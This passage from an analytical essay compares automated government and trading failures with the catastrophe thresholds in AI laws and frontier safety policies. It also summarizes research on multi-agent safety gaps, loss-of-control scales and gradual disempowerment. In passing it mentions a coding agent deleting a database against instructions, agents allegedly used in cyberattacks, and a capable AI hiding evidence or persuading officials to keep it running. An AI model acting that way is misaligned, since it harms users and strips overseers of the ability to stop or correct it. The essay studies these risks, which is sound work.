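A language model can also contribute to harm without access to any institution's systems if officials act on what it writes. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants to scholars, museums and other organizations, together worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to establish how officials had chosen which grants to cancel.

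NEH staff had first rated the grants awarded under President Biden by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that Trump had created, then took over the review. Neither had experience managing grants or judging humanities research. To find more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "not applicable", Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and be under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications.

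ChatGPT's answers linked all of these projects to DEI:

- restoring a house from Albany's Dutch colonial period
- digitizing old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra
- publishing the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome
- studying how the plastics industry influenced city building codes
- making a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust

McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have been supplying the reasons Fox seemed to want. That is possible, but the question alone could explain many of the answers, because it asked whether a project related "at all" to diversity, and almost any project about history or culture does.

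Fox added the answers to the lists he and Cavanaugh gave to NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who didn't know that ChatGPT had written the answers. McDonald asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated reasons showed no connection to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff sent the cancellation notices from email addresses outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom, and delivered 1,208 of them in one night.

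In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations had violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination against particular viewpoints. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", and noted that the government couldn't identify any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal had similarly rejected Air Canada's argument that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

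McMahon ordered the government to rescind the cancellations. It appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the case was still open in late August.

The court record shows that officials used ChatGPT to justify cancelling grants, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT caused most of the harm. Judge McMahon found that DOGE had cancelled 1,057 grants solely because they were marked as DEI. Some of these may have already been linked to DEI by NEH staff, because the final lists combined the staff's ratings with ChatGPT's. DOGE's cancellation lists had about 1,477 grants, so roughly 420 of the cancelled grants weren't marked as DEI. DOGE spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under Biden. It would probably have cancelled many of the same grants even if ChatGPT had answered "no" more often.

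Fox had also searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot" before his first meeting with NEH's leaders. ChatGPT made it easy to write a reason for each grant, but people wanted those reasons and sent the notices. A more capable model might have produced the objection that a Dutch colonial house has little to do with DEI. McDonald made similar objections, with far more knowledge of the agency, and DOGE overruled him.

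### Agents that leave safety to the rest of the team

Organizations can also divide a large task among several agents, as an office divides work among officials. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models that act safely alone also do so in a team. They used five models from the AI company Anthropic. In each test, the job went to either a single agent or a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

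One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. These goals conflicted. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with perfect choices, the average cost would be:

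(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to decide how much to prioritize safety over cost. In a second task, they built a news recommender that was supposed to attract many views while showing hardly any misinformation, but the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. The table shows how far the basic team's average safety score fell below the single agent's.

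| Model | Sepsis: drop in share of cases caught | News: drop in share of accurate articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (the most capable) | 59 points | 3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point | 12 to 17 points |
| Opus 4.1 | About 5 points | 12 to 17 points |

A drop of 59 points means the team's program missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients. The most capable model had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other, so a good result on one job doesn't show that the same model will be safe in a team on another.

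The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Another AI model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis job, but only about 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. Much like the official Weber described as a cog in the mechanism, an agent that keeps to its own part is following instructions, which is usually what its developers want.

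Group chats and reviews by other agents didn't reliably close the gap. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close it on the sepsis job either. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, then make one agent responsible for meeting them, with the power to change any file. That power resembles an official's override, since the agent could correct work that formally belonged to another agent.

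The model that assessed the study's transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news job, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. The researchers also chose jobs on which earlier work had found teams to be less safe, so the gap could be smaller in ordinary work. In a further test, where teams wrote consulting proposals, Opus 4.1's teams scored clearly lower on ethics than a single agent, but the gaps were smaller for most other models.

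### Fewer mistakes, but more to lose

More capable agents could still be safer overall, because they make fewer mistakes and are more likely to question an absurd instruction. Unlike Knight's router, a modern agent would probably stop buying shares once it had filled an order. The single agents in the sepsis test also noticed more of the harm than the teams did. The danger from such mistakes on any given task should fall as capability rises.

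But people give better agents more to do. Yue connected OpenClaw to her real inbox after it had done well on the test one. With invented numbers, one user's losses from an agent's mistakes might change like this:

| | Tasks a year | Share wrong | Loss per mistake | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early agent | 200 | 5% | $10 | $100 |
| Better agent with more tasks | 2,000 | 0.5% | $10 | $100 |
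| Better agent that also makes payments | 2,000 | 0.5% | $100 | $1,000 |

The better agent makes a tenth as many mistakes per task. The user's total loss stays the same if the agent does ten times as many tasks, and rises tenfold if each mistake also costs ten times as much. Even with the tenfold loss, the user may be happy, because the agent does far more work and the loss per task is still 50 cents, as it was with the early agent. The arrangement is worse for anyone who bears part of the loss without having chosen the agent, such as a landlord who doesn't get the rent.

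When an instruction is bad, as it was in Robodebt, an agent's warning helps only if the agent can refuse or someone with authority listens. An agent that refuses too readily would also be a problem, because a welfare agency can't run a lawful programme if its software picks which rules to apply.

More capable agents can also be more dangerous, especially if they have bad goals, because they may break into systems that nobody connected them to. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including a July incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Blycha and colleagues note that the state alleged OpenAI had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

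Yue's agent could delete her emails because she had given it access to them. But in a cyberattack, an agent reaches systems that nobody has given it access to, so a list of its permissions would understate what it can reach. Such a list would have been complete for Robodebt's software.

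## How the recorded harms compare with catastrophe

Most laws and company policies on advanced AI aim to prevent catastrophes, which they define by a number of deaths or a sum of money. The table puts the main cases on one scale to compare their size with those definitions. The US dollar figures assume 68 US cents to the Australian dollar and $1.15 to the euro.

| Case | People affected | Money | Deaths | Duration | What could be undone |
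|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 with averaged debts | $1.2 billion demanded, $510 million of it collected | Many linked to debts; no established total | More than four years | The payments, but not deaths or illness |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 43,753 recognised parents, and their children | $7.9 billion spent on redress by the end of 2025 | No established total | Years; the strict rule ended in 2019 | The debts, but not children's time in care |
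| Michigan unemployment | About 44,100 wrong fraud findings | $41 million in refunds and settlement | No established total | 22 months | Most of the money |
| Knight Capital | One firm, its investors and other traders | $460 million lost | None known | 45 minutes | Very little; nearly all the trades stood |
| 2010 flash crash | Holders of US shares | About $1 trillion, mostly regained | None known | 36 minutes | Nearly all of it |

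No single measure ranks the cases well. The flash crash involved by far the most money, but most shareholders were no worse off an hour later. Knight lost nearly as much in 45 minutes as Robodebt collected in more than four years, but Knight's losses didn't force anyone to choose between covering them and paying rent, as Robodebt's demands could. Ranking by money would make Horizon look minor, because its worst effect was helping to convict innocent people.

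The Dutch figure is the cost of repairing the harm, including running the redress operation. The families' own losses may still have passed $1 billion. That would take an average loss of about €20,000 per recognised parent, and two years of full recovery would have cost the low-income family in the earlier example €23,040.

### Where laws and companies draw the line

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

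- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical text. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). An earlier version of the act tied safety incidents to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

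OpenAI has used two very different thresholds for harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws such as SB 53, refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy on the most serious risks, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI explained that it set the second threshold high so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that its safeguards also address smaller harms.

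This definition of severe harm comes from the April 2025 version of the policy and may change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company thought the policy no longer fitted the systems it was building, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

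Other fields set different thresholds. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers call a loss catastrophic when it reaches roughly hundreds of millions of dollars. The paper reserves the term "societal-scale" for losses too large for private insurers to cover. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) draws on the "severe harm" level used by the UK's National Protective Security Authority, because Google DeepMind's safety case had not defined the term.

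None of the main cases involved a frontier model, so none would count as a catastrophe under SB 53, however large the harm. The last column below considers only the size of the harm. It leaves out the flash crash, which would exceed every monetary threshold if losses lasting under an hour counted, but probably none otherwise.

| Definition | Money | People | Single incident? | Cases large enough |
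|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' catastrophe | Hundreds of millions of dollars | No line | One loss event | Knight; Robodebt and the Dutch scandal if each is one event |
| SB 53 and RAISE | More than $1 billion | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Yes | Perhaps Robodebt and the Dutch scandal, if each is one incident |
| OpenAI's governance framework | $1 billion | More than 50 killed | Yes | Perhaps the Dutch scandal, if it is one incident |
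| NPSA's severe harm | Billions of pounds | 101 to 1,000 killed, or thousands of casualties | Yes | The Dutch scandal, if it is one incident and redress costs count |
| OpenAI's preparedness policy | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Not stated | None |

Robodebt probably falls short of SB 53's monetary threshold, because people who never paid a false demand didn't lose that money. It might exceed the injury threshold. SB 53 doesn't define serious injury, but if psychiatric illness counts, then to exceed that threshold Robodebt would need to have seriously harmed only about one in 8,500 of the people with averaged debts.

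### Why a single-incident line can miss a slow harm

Robodebt could count as one incident, because one faulty rule produced all the debts, or as hundreds of thousands of incidents averaging about A$4,070 each. Counting each week as an incident would still leave the total far below $1 billion, at about $55 million even if all 20,000 letters sent in a week had led to an average debt. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that these laws do not define the general term "incident", so a court or regulator would have to choose how to count.

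OpenAI's policy can also exclude slow harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the policy tracks a risk only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Wrong bills that build up over years are not immediate, and an agency can refund them. Their worst effects may be irreversible, but those effects are also the hardest to measure in advance.

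There are two good reasons to focus on single incidents. First, an incident has a date, which makes it easier to set a reporting deadline and find the cause. Second, without a limit like this, almost any popular product would eventually count as catastrophic. If a million users each lost $100 a year to an AI system's mistakes, the total would reach $1 billion in ten years.

A law could instead add up all the harm from one fault over a year. This would cover more slow harms, though not Robodebt's collections, which averaged less than $130 million a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes judging misuse risks by expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, minus the harm expected without AI. By this measure, a 10% yearly chance of a $1.2 billion harm is as bad as a 0.1% yearly chance of a $120 billion harm, so a policy that covers only the $120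 billion harm would leave out an equally large risk.

### Apollo's scale of severity and persistence

Apollo Research, an organization that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has proposed a scale for loss of control over AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They placed these on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. It doesn't depend on whether the damage can be repaired afterwards.

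The scale has three levels:

- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain, as when a coding agent wiped a company's database against instructions.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but people can eventually contain it.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

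The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted the figure for inflation. They converted dollars into a score with this formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Applying the formula to the recorded cases gives these results:

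| Case | Amount used | Score | Level by money alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | $41 million | 51.6 | Deviation |
| Knight Capital | $460 million | 58.8 | Deviation |
| Robodebt | $1.2 billion demanded | 61.6 | Deviation, just below the line at 62.0 |
| Dutch scandal | $7.9 billion in redress | 67.1 | Bounded |
| Flash crash | $1 trillion, briefly | 81.4 | Bounded, if temporary losses count |

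The scale is logarithmic, so the scores make the cases look closer to extinction than they are. Knight scores 58.8 out of 100, but its loss was less than a millionth of the $550 trillion at the top of the scale. The least costly of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, or 65 times Knight's loss.

Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, reasoning that harms which take longer to stop usually cost more. That works poorly for these cases. Robodebt and Knight cost similar amounts in cash, but Robodebt was far more persistent, even though a minister could have ended it with one instruction. The flash crash was severe for a few minutes but not persistent, since futures prices began to recover after a five-second pause, so it belongs under deviation despite its score.

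The Dutch scandal is therefore the only case that fits the bounded level on both axes, but it is also the case in which software mattered least. The scale is meant for AI systems that escape human direction, whereas Dutch officials and Robodebt's managers were applying rules they had chosen. None of the cases is a clear example of a weak automated system causing harm at the bounded level.

Measuring harm in money also understates the harm to poor people. Stix and colleagues suggest that future work could rate the damage to each person's health from 0 to 1. If Robodebt caused average damage of 0.01 across 433,000 people, its total would be 4,330. Knight's total would be close to zero.

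### The same fault in many institutions

The recorded harms could be small only because each faulty system served one organization or one country. But many institutions now build on the same few AI models. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that many failures may then happen together.

The cases show that one faulty program can spread the same error across a country. This happened in Australia's welfare system and in the UK, where Horizon put the same faulty accounting into Post Office branches. But no case shows separate governments failing at once because they had bought the same software. For that to happen, they would also have to give the software similar powers and ignore one another's warnings.

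Robodebt's false demands averaged about $48 per person across Australia's population of 25 million. The same failure across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries with about 1.4 billion people, would produce about $67 billion in false demands. That is far above SB 53's threshold but below OpenAI's, which is hundreds of billions of dollars. But about 24 million people would receive the demands, and if one in 10,000 of them died or suffered grave injury as a result, the 2,400 victims would meet OpenAI's threshold for deaths and grave injuries. A failure on that scale could therefore be a catastrophe by OpenAI's standard even if the software were no more capable than Robodebt's.

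### Cascades through critical infrastructure

A failure can also spread between systems that don't share any software. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how a small disturbance can spread through connected systems, overload other parts and eventually make the whole network fail. Suppose ten power stations each run at 90% of capacity. If one fails, the other nine must run at 100%. If a second fails, the remaining eight would have to run at 112.5%, so they may all shut down.

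The 2010 flash crash is good evidence that automated reactions can carry a disturbance from one market to another faster than people can understand it. It doesn't show that a disturbance can spread from markets to electricity, water or hospitals and keep them from recovering. But pausing trading worked in 2010, and an exchange can do that with little harm, whereas pausing a power grid causes a blackout. Infrastructure is therefore more dangerous than the flash crash alone would suggest.

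Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from a failure to a catastrophe needs its own evidence. The recorded cases include real-world harm, some spread, and slow intervention, but no case in which a society lost the ability to recover.

### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent AI abruptly ruins humanity's future, with an accumulative one. In the second, smaller harms weaken society over many years until it collapses from a shock it could otherwise have survived.

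Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a fictional world of 2040, in which AI has spread propaganda, made household devices easy to hack, expanded surveillance and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Financial markets crash, people who no longer trust official information resist efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

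The cases suggest that automated harm can use up public money and trust long after the software stops. The Dutch government is still assessing claims years after abandoning the strict rule. Australia introduced its aged care tool without carrying out two of the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations. The cases don't establish that damage builds up faster than institutions repair it.

The theory works only if damage outpaces recovery. Suppose each scandal lowers a country's resilience by three points, and the country regains two points a year. A scandal every year would lower resilience by a point a year until the country couldn't withstand some shock, but if scandals came every two years, it would recover fully each time. Markets improved their safeguards after 2010, so at least some institutions repair themselves. Nobody has measured the balance between damage and recovery across a whole society,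 and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate where the critical point lies.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. But the pandemic is also evidence of resilience, since economies and supply chains recovered. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that such a complex process is impossible to predict, and replies that the complexity is a reason to monitor and simulate how harms combine.

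In *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, a podcast introduced by Hendrix (2026), the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that AI erodes institutions even when it works as intended, by weakening expertise, decision-making and human connection. If they are right, an agency could make fewer errors while losing the people who would recognise a bad rule.

### Gradual disempowerment

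*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any sudden disaster. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need people's work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour.

If AI replaced most of that work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to keep citizens content. Companies that grew rich from AI could use their wealth to influence laws and culture, which would make the change harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

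Robodebt supports a small part of the argument. Once debts no longer needed an officer's agreement, officers who had doubts were much less able to stop them. The scheme also targeted people on welfare, whose work the state depended on less than other people's. Yet they could still sue, vote and talk to journalists, and they eventually won refunds and compensation. The Dutch scandal brought down a cabinet. Neither case shows institutions becoming independent of the public, let alone permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that delegating decisions to AI isn't disempowerment while people can still replace the system or change the arrangement.

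Gradual disempowerment also requires far more capability than Robodebt had. A rule engine can replace a clerk at one task, but Kulveit and colleagues describe AI that can compete with people in almost every job. Their argument is therefore a reason to worry about capable AI inside institutions, but it gives little support to the claim that formalization lets weak systems cause catastrophes. Apollo's scale leaves out disempowerment because its nature is uncertain, and a law aimed at single incidents would probably miss it too.

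### Why institutional harm usually stops

Software can cause institutional harm only while enough people treat its outputs as binding. A Robodebt demand was a number in a database until officials cut somebody's benefit or took their tax refund because of it. Knight's trades were binding because exchanges and courts would enforce them. Software that directly controls a power station or a drug pump is an exception, because its commands take physical effect without anybody's cooperation.

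Political and legal decisions have also ended most of the recorded harms. The Australian government stopped relying on averaged income in November 2019, and a Dutch court had abandoned the strict recovery rule a month earlier. After that, those rules could cause little new harm, although the earlier damage remained. A pathogen, by contrast, would keep spreading even after every government agreed to stop it. If infections doubled every week, 100 cases would become more than 100,000 in ten weeks.

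Officials had the power to stop Robodebt, which is a strong reason not to treat it as a small version of extinction. But that power helps less if nobody uses it, and Australian officials received warnings for five years. A capable AI agent with a bad goal might also hide evidence or persuade officials to keep it running. None of the main cases tests that possibility, because none involved software with a goal that being switched off would frustrate.

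Some routes to mass death require technical ability that paperwork cannot replace. OpenAI's governance framework notes that building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialized equipment. For biological weapons, its middle risk tier covers models that give novices meaningful help in making a known threat, and its highest tier includes models that help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. A program that divides income by 26 could not help with either kind of weapon, regardless of which institution used it.

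Formalization could still remove a safeguard. A laboratory supplier that approved online orders automatically might accept one that an experienced employee would have questioned. Even very simple software could make that mistake, but whoever placed the order would have to know what to buy and how to make a weapon from it.

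## Whether capability thresholds would have caught these cases

One danger that frontier safety policies address is an AI model that could tell that customer what to order and how to use it. In these policies, AI developers explain how they will look for and respond to the worst risks from their most capable models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that 12 companies had published such a policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds among the elements these policies share.

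### What the developers test for

The best-known policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| Policy | Main abilities covered | What crossing a threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Helping to make chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by an AI system that people rely on; automating research | Stronger protections, and a public analysis of the risk |
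| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025, under revision) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development too at "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Weapons; cyberattacks; AI research and misalignment | Plans to reduce the risk |

Anthropic and OpenAI set their capability thresholds high. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Its higher threshold covers models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon of that kind. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines its High level as abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and its Critical level as abilities that could open new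 ones.

Developers run tests and then make a judgement. They can test a model's hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Google DeepMind (2025) described using early-warning tests as part of a wider assessment of whether a risk is acceptable. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticized the policy for still depending on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

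Crossing a capability threshold can delay a company's work and increase the computing it needs. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that tests and expert opinion could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model in development. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach that level. By then OpenAI had isolated its work on Astra more strictly and paused many jobs until they met the new standard. It also monitored Astra whenever the model used tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring of this kind added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models.

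Anthropic would cross its research threshold if AI systems could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if automation seemed to have doubled the pace at which AI improves. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If AI normally became nine times better each year by some measure, it would instead become 81 times better (9 × 9).

Even experts with inside information can disagree about such a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its research threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected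 from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Anthropic's policy also lists stricter measures that the company recommends for the whole industry but doesn't promise to adopt alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

### Counting the computing used in training

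Lawmakers often use a compute threshold, which is easier to check than a model's abilities. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and also counts later rounds of training.

A common estimate for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

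Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text a model learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's. Training one with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which exceeds both.

A developer that crosses the EU's line must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. It can also try to show that its model doesn't pose systemic risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

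Compute is only a rough guide to ability. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the relationship changes as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. A model could then have that ability without reaching either compute threshold.

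### Why none of the triggers would have fired

None of the software in the main cases comes close to these thresholds.

| Case | Most demanding thing the software did | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Matched records and divided income by the number of fortnights | None |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Added up points for several dozen risk factors | A small statistical model |
| Australian aged care | Applied rules to an assessor's answers | None, if people wrote all the rules |
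| Michigan unemployment | Compared records and averaged earnings | None |
| Post Office Horizon | Kept accounts | None |
| Knight Capital | Sent share orders without counting them | None |
| 2010 flash crash | Sold 9% of recent trading volume | None for the selling program |

The Dutch score is the only one that developers clearly built from past data. Suppose they used 50 factors and 100,000 past claims, went through the data 1,000 times, and needed four operations for each factor in each claim. Training would then have taken 20 billion operations, and the EU's threshold is 500 trillion times that number.

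Anthropic's sabotage threshold comes closest to catching these cases because it is based on a system's position as well as its ability. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Robodebt's software and Knight's router arguably met both conditions. But the threshold also requires a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive people, enough that the system could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Neither program could pursue goals, so neither would have met the threshold.

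Capability thresholds also measure the wrong thing in some of these cases. Knight's function was dangerous because it lacked the ability to stop at the right number of shares. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, describes a similar problem with definitions of AI that require a system to achieve its goals. They would exclude a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians, even though that failure makes the car dangerous.

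The cancelled humanities grants are different because they involved a general-purpose model. ChatGPT's model may have crossed the EU's compute threshold, but OpenAI doesn't publish how much compute it used for training. If the model did cross the threshold, OpenAI would have had to test it for systemic risks. Those tests probably wouldn't have covered two officials asking the model whether a grant related "at all" to diversity, or an agency head who didn't know where the answers came from.

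### Whether the software would count as AI

The EU AI Act also has rules for AI systems that use far less computing, but they apply only to programs that meet the Act's definition of an AI system. The central test is whether a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The Act's introduction excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

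Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the test covers how developers built a system as well as how it runs, because a system can infer its rules from data before anyone uses it. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, some established optimisation methods, simple rules of thumb, and predictions that need only a basic statistical rule, such as forecasting a price from its past average. But an expert system that reasons from knowledge its designers have encoded can count as AI. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final ruling.

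Robodebt's income averaging would almost certainly fail the same test, though EU law doesn't apply to Australian agencies. People chose the calculation, and the software applied it to each record without inferring how to produce the result.

The Dutch score would probably pass. Its developers derived it from past claims, and it adjusted itself as new results came in. A lawyer could argue that adding up points is too simple to count, especially since the guidelines exclude standard statistical methods such as linear and logistic regression in some circumstances. But the model had learned from data which families an official should examine, and that goes well beyond calculating an average.

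The aged care tool is harder to classify. If officials wrote every rule that turns answers into a funding level, it would fail the test, and the health department's statement that it isn't AI would be right. If analysts used statistical software to decide which answers should lead to which level, the rules weren't defined by people alone. The department used 200,000 assessments to adjust the algorithm, which could describe either method. In both cases, the assessor couldn't change the result.

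The test also treats very similar programs differently. An agency could list the points that a trained model gives each risk factor and have a committee adopt the list as a written rule. A new program applying that rule would give every family the same score as the model did, but the agency could argue that it was no longer using AI.

A broader definition of AI that covered Robodebt's arithmetic would also cover most payroll spreadsheets. Schuett thinks lawmakers should define a law's scope by the technical methods, uses and abilities that cause the risks they want to reduce, rather than by the term AI. Under that approach, a law could cover automated debt recovery whether a department used a neural network or a formula.

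### The case for leaving benefits formulas to other laws

Developers can fairly say that they never meant their thresholds to cover a benefits formula. Anthropic's policy covers the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence, and the company handles other risks through its usage policy and research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI likewise works outside its Preparedness Framework to address the risk that its models will manipulate people's opinions.

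These policies also bind only the companies that wrote them. DHS didn't use a frontier developer's model to average incomes, so no frontier developer could have withheld the system or added a safeguard to it.

Other laws already covered much of the harm. Australian law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, and Dutch privacy law prohibited the way the benefits office used nationality. The SEC's market access rule required the kind of limit that would have stopped Knight's orders. These institutions broke rules that already applied to them, and they would probably have broken an AI policy too. A company that had to investigate every faulty formula would also have less time to check whether its models could help make a biological weapon.

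This defence is convincing for Robodebt and Knight, but it is weaker where other law is missing or is itself the problem. In Australian aged care, the law prevents the assessor from correcting the algorithm. The defence also doesn't help when a frontier model causes a kind of harm its developer hasn't listed. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The companies concentrated on familiar categories such as weapons and cyberattacks.

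### When the setting changes but the model does not

A more serious criticism is that thresholds based only on ability can miss even the dangers these policies are meant to catch, because they don't account for changes in the model's surroundings. If institutions let more software act without human approval, a model can become more dangerous even though its abilities haven't changed.

As before, H(c, f) is the harm at capability c and formalization f. Suppose a company sets its threshold at c*, the lowest capability that can do harm of size X at today's level of formalization, f₀, so that H(c*, f₀) = X. If formalization then rises to f₁, the capability needed to do that much harm may fall below c*. Models between this new level and c* could then do harm of size X without triggering any extra safeguards.

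The model of harm from error shows how large the change can be. In this invented example, agencies always use the same AI model, which gets 1% of decisions wrong.

| Setting | Decisions per day | Days until stopped | Loss per wrong decision | Share not corrected | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check every draft | 1,000 | 10 | $1,000 | 10% | $10,000 |
| The agency issues results unchecked | 1,000 | 30 | $1,000 | 50% | $150,000 |
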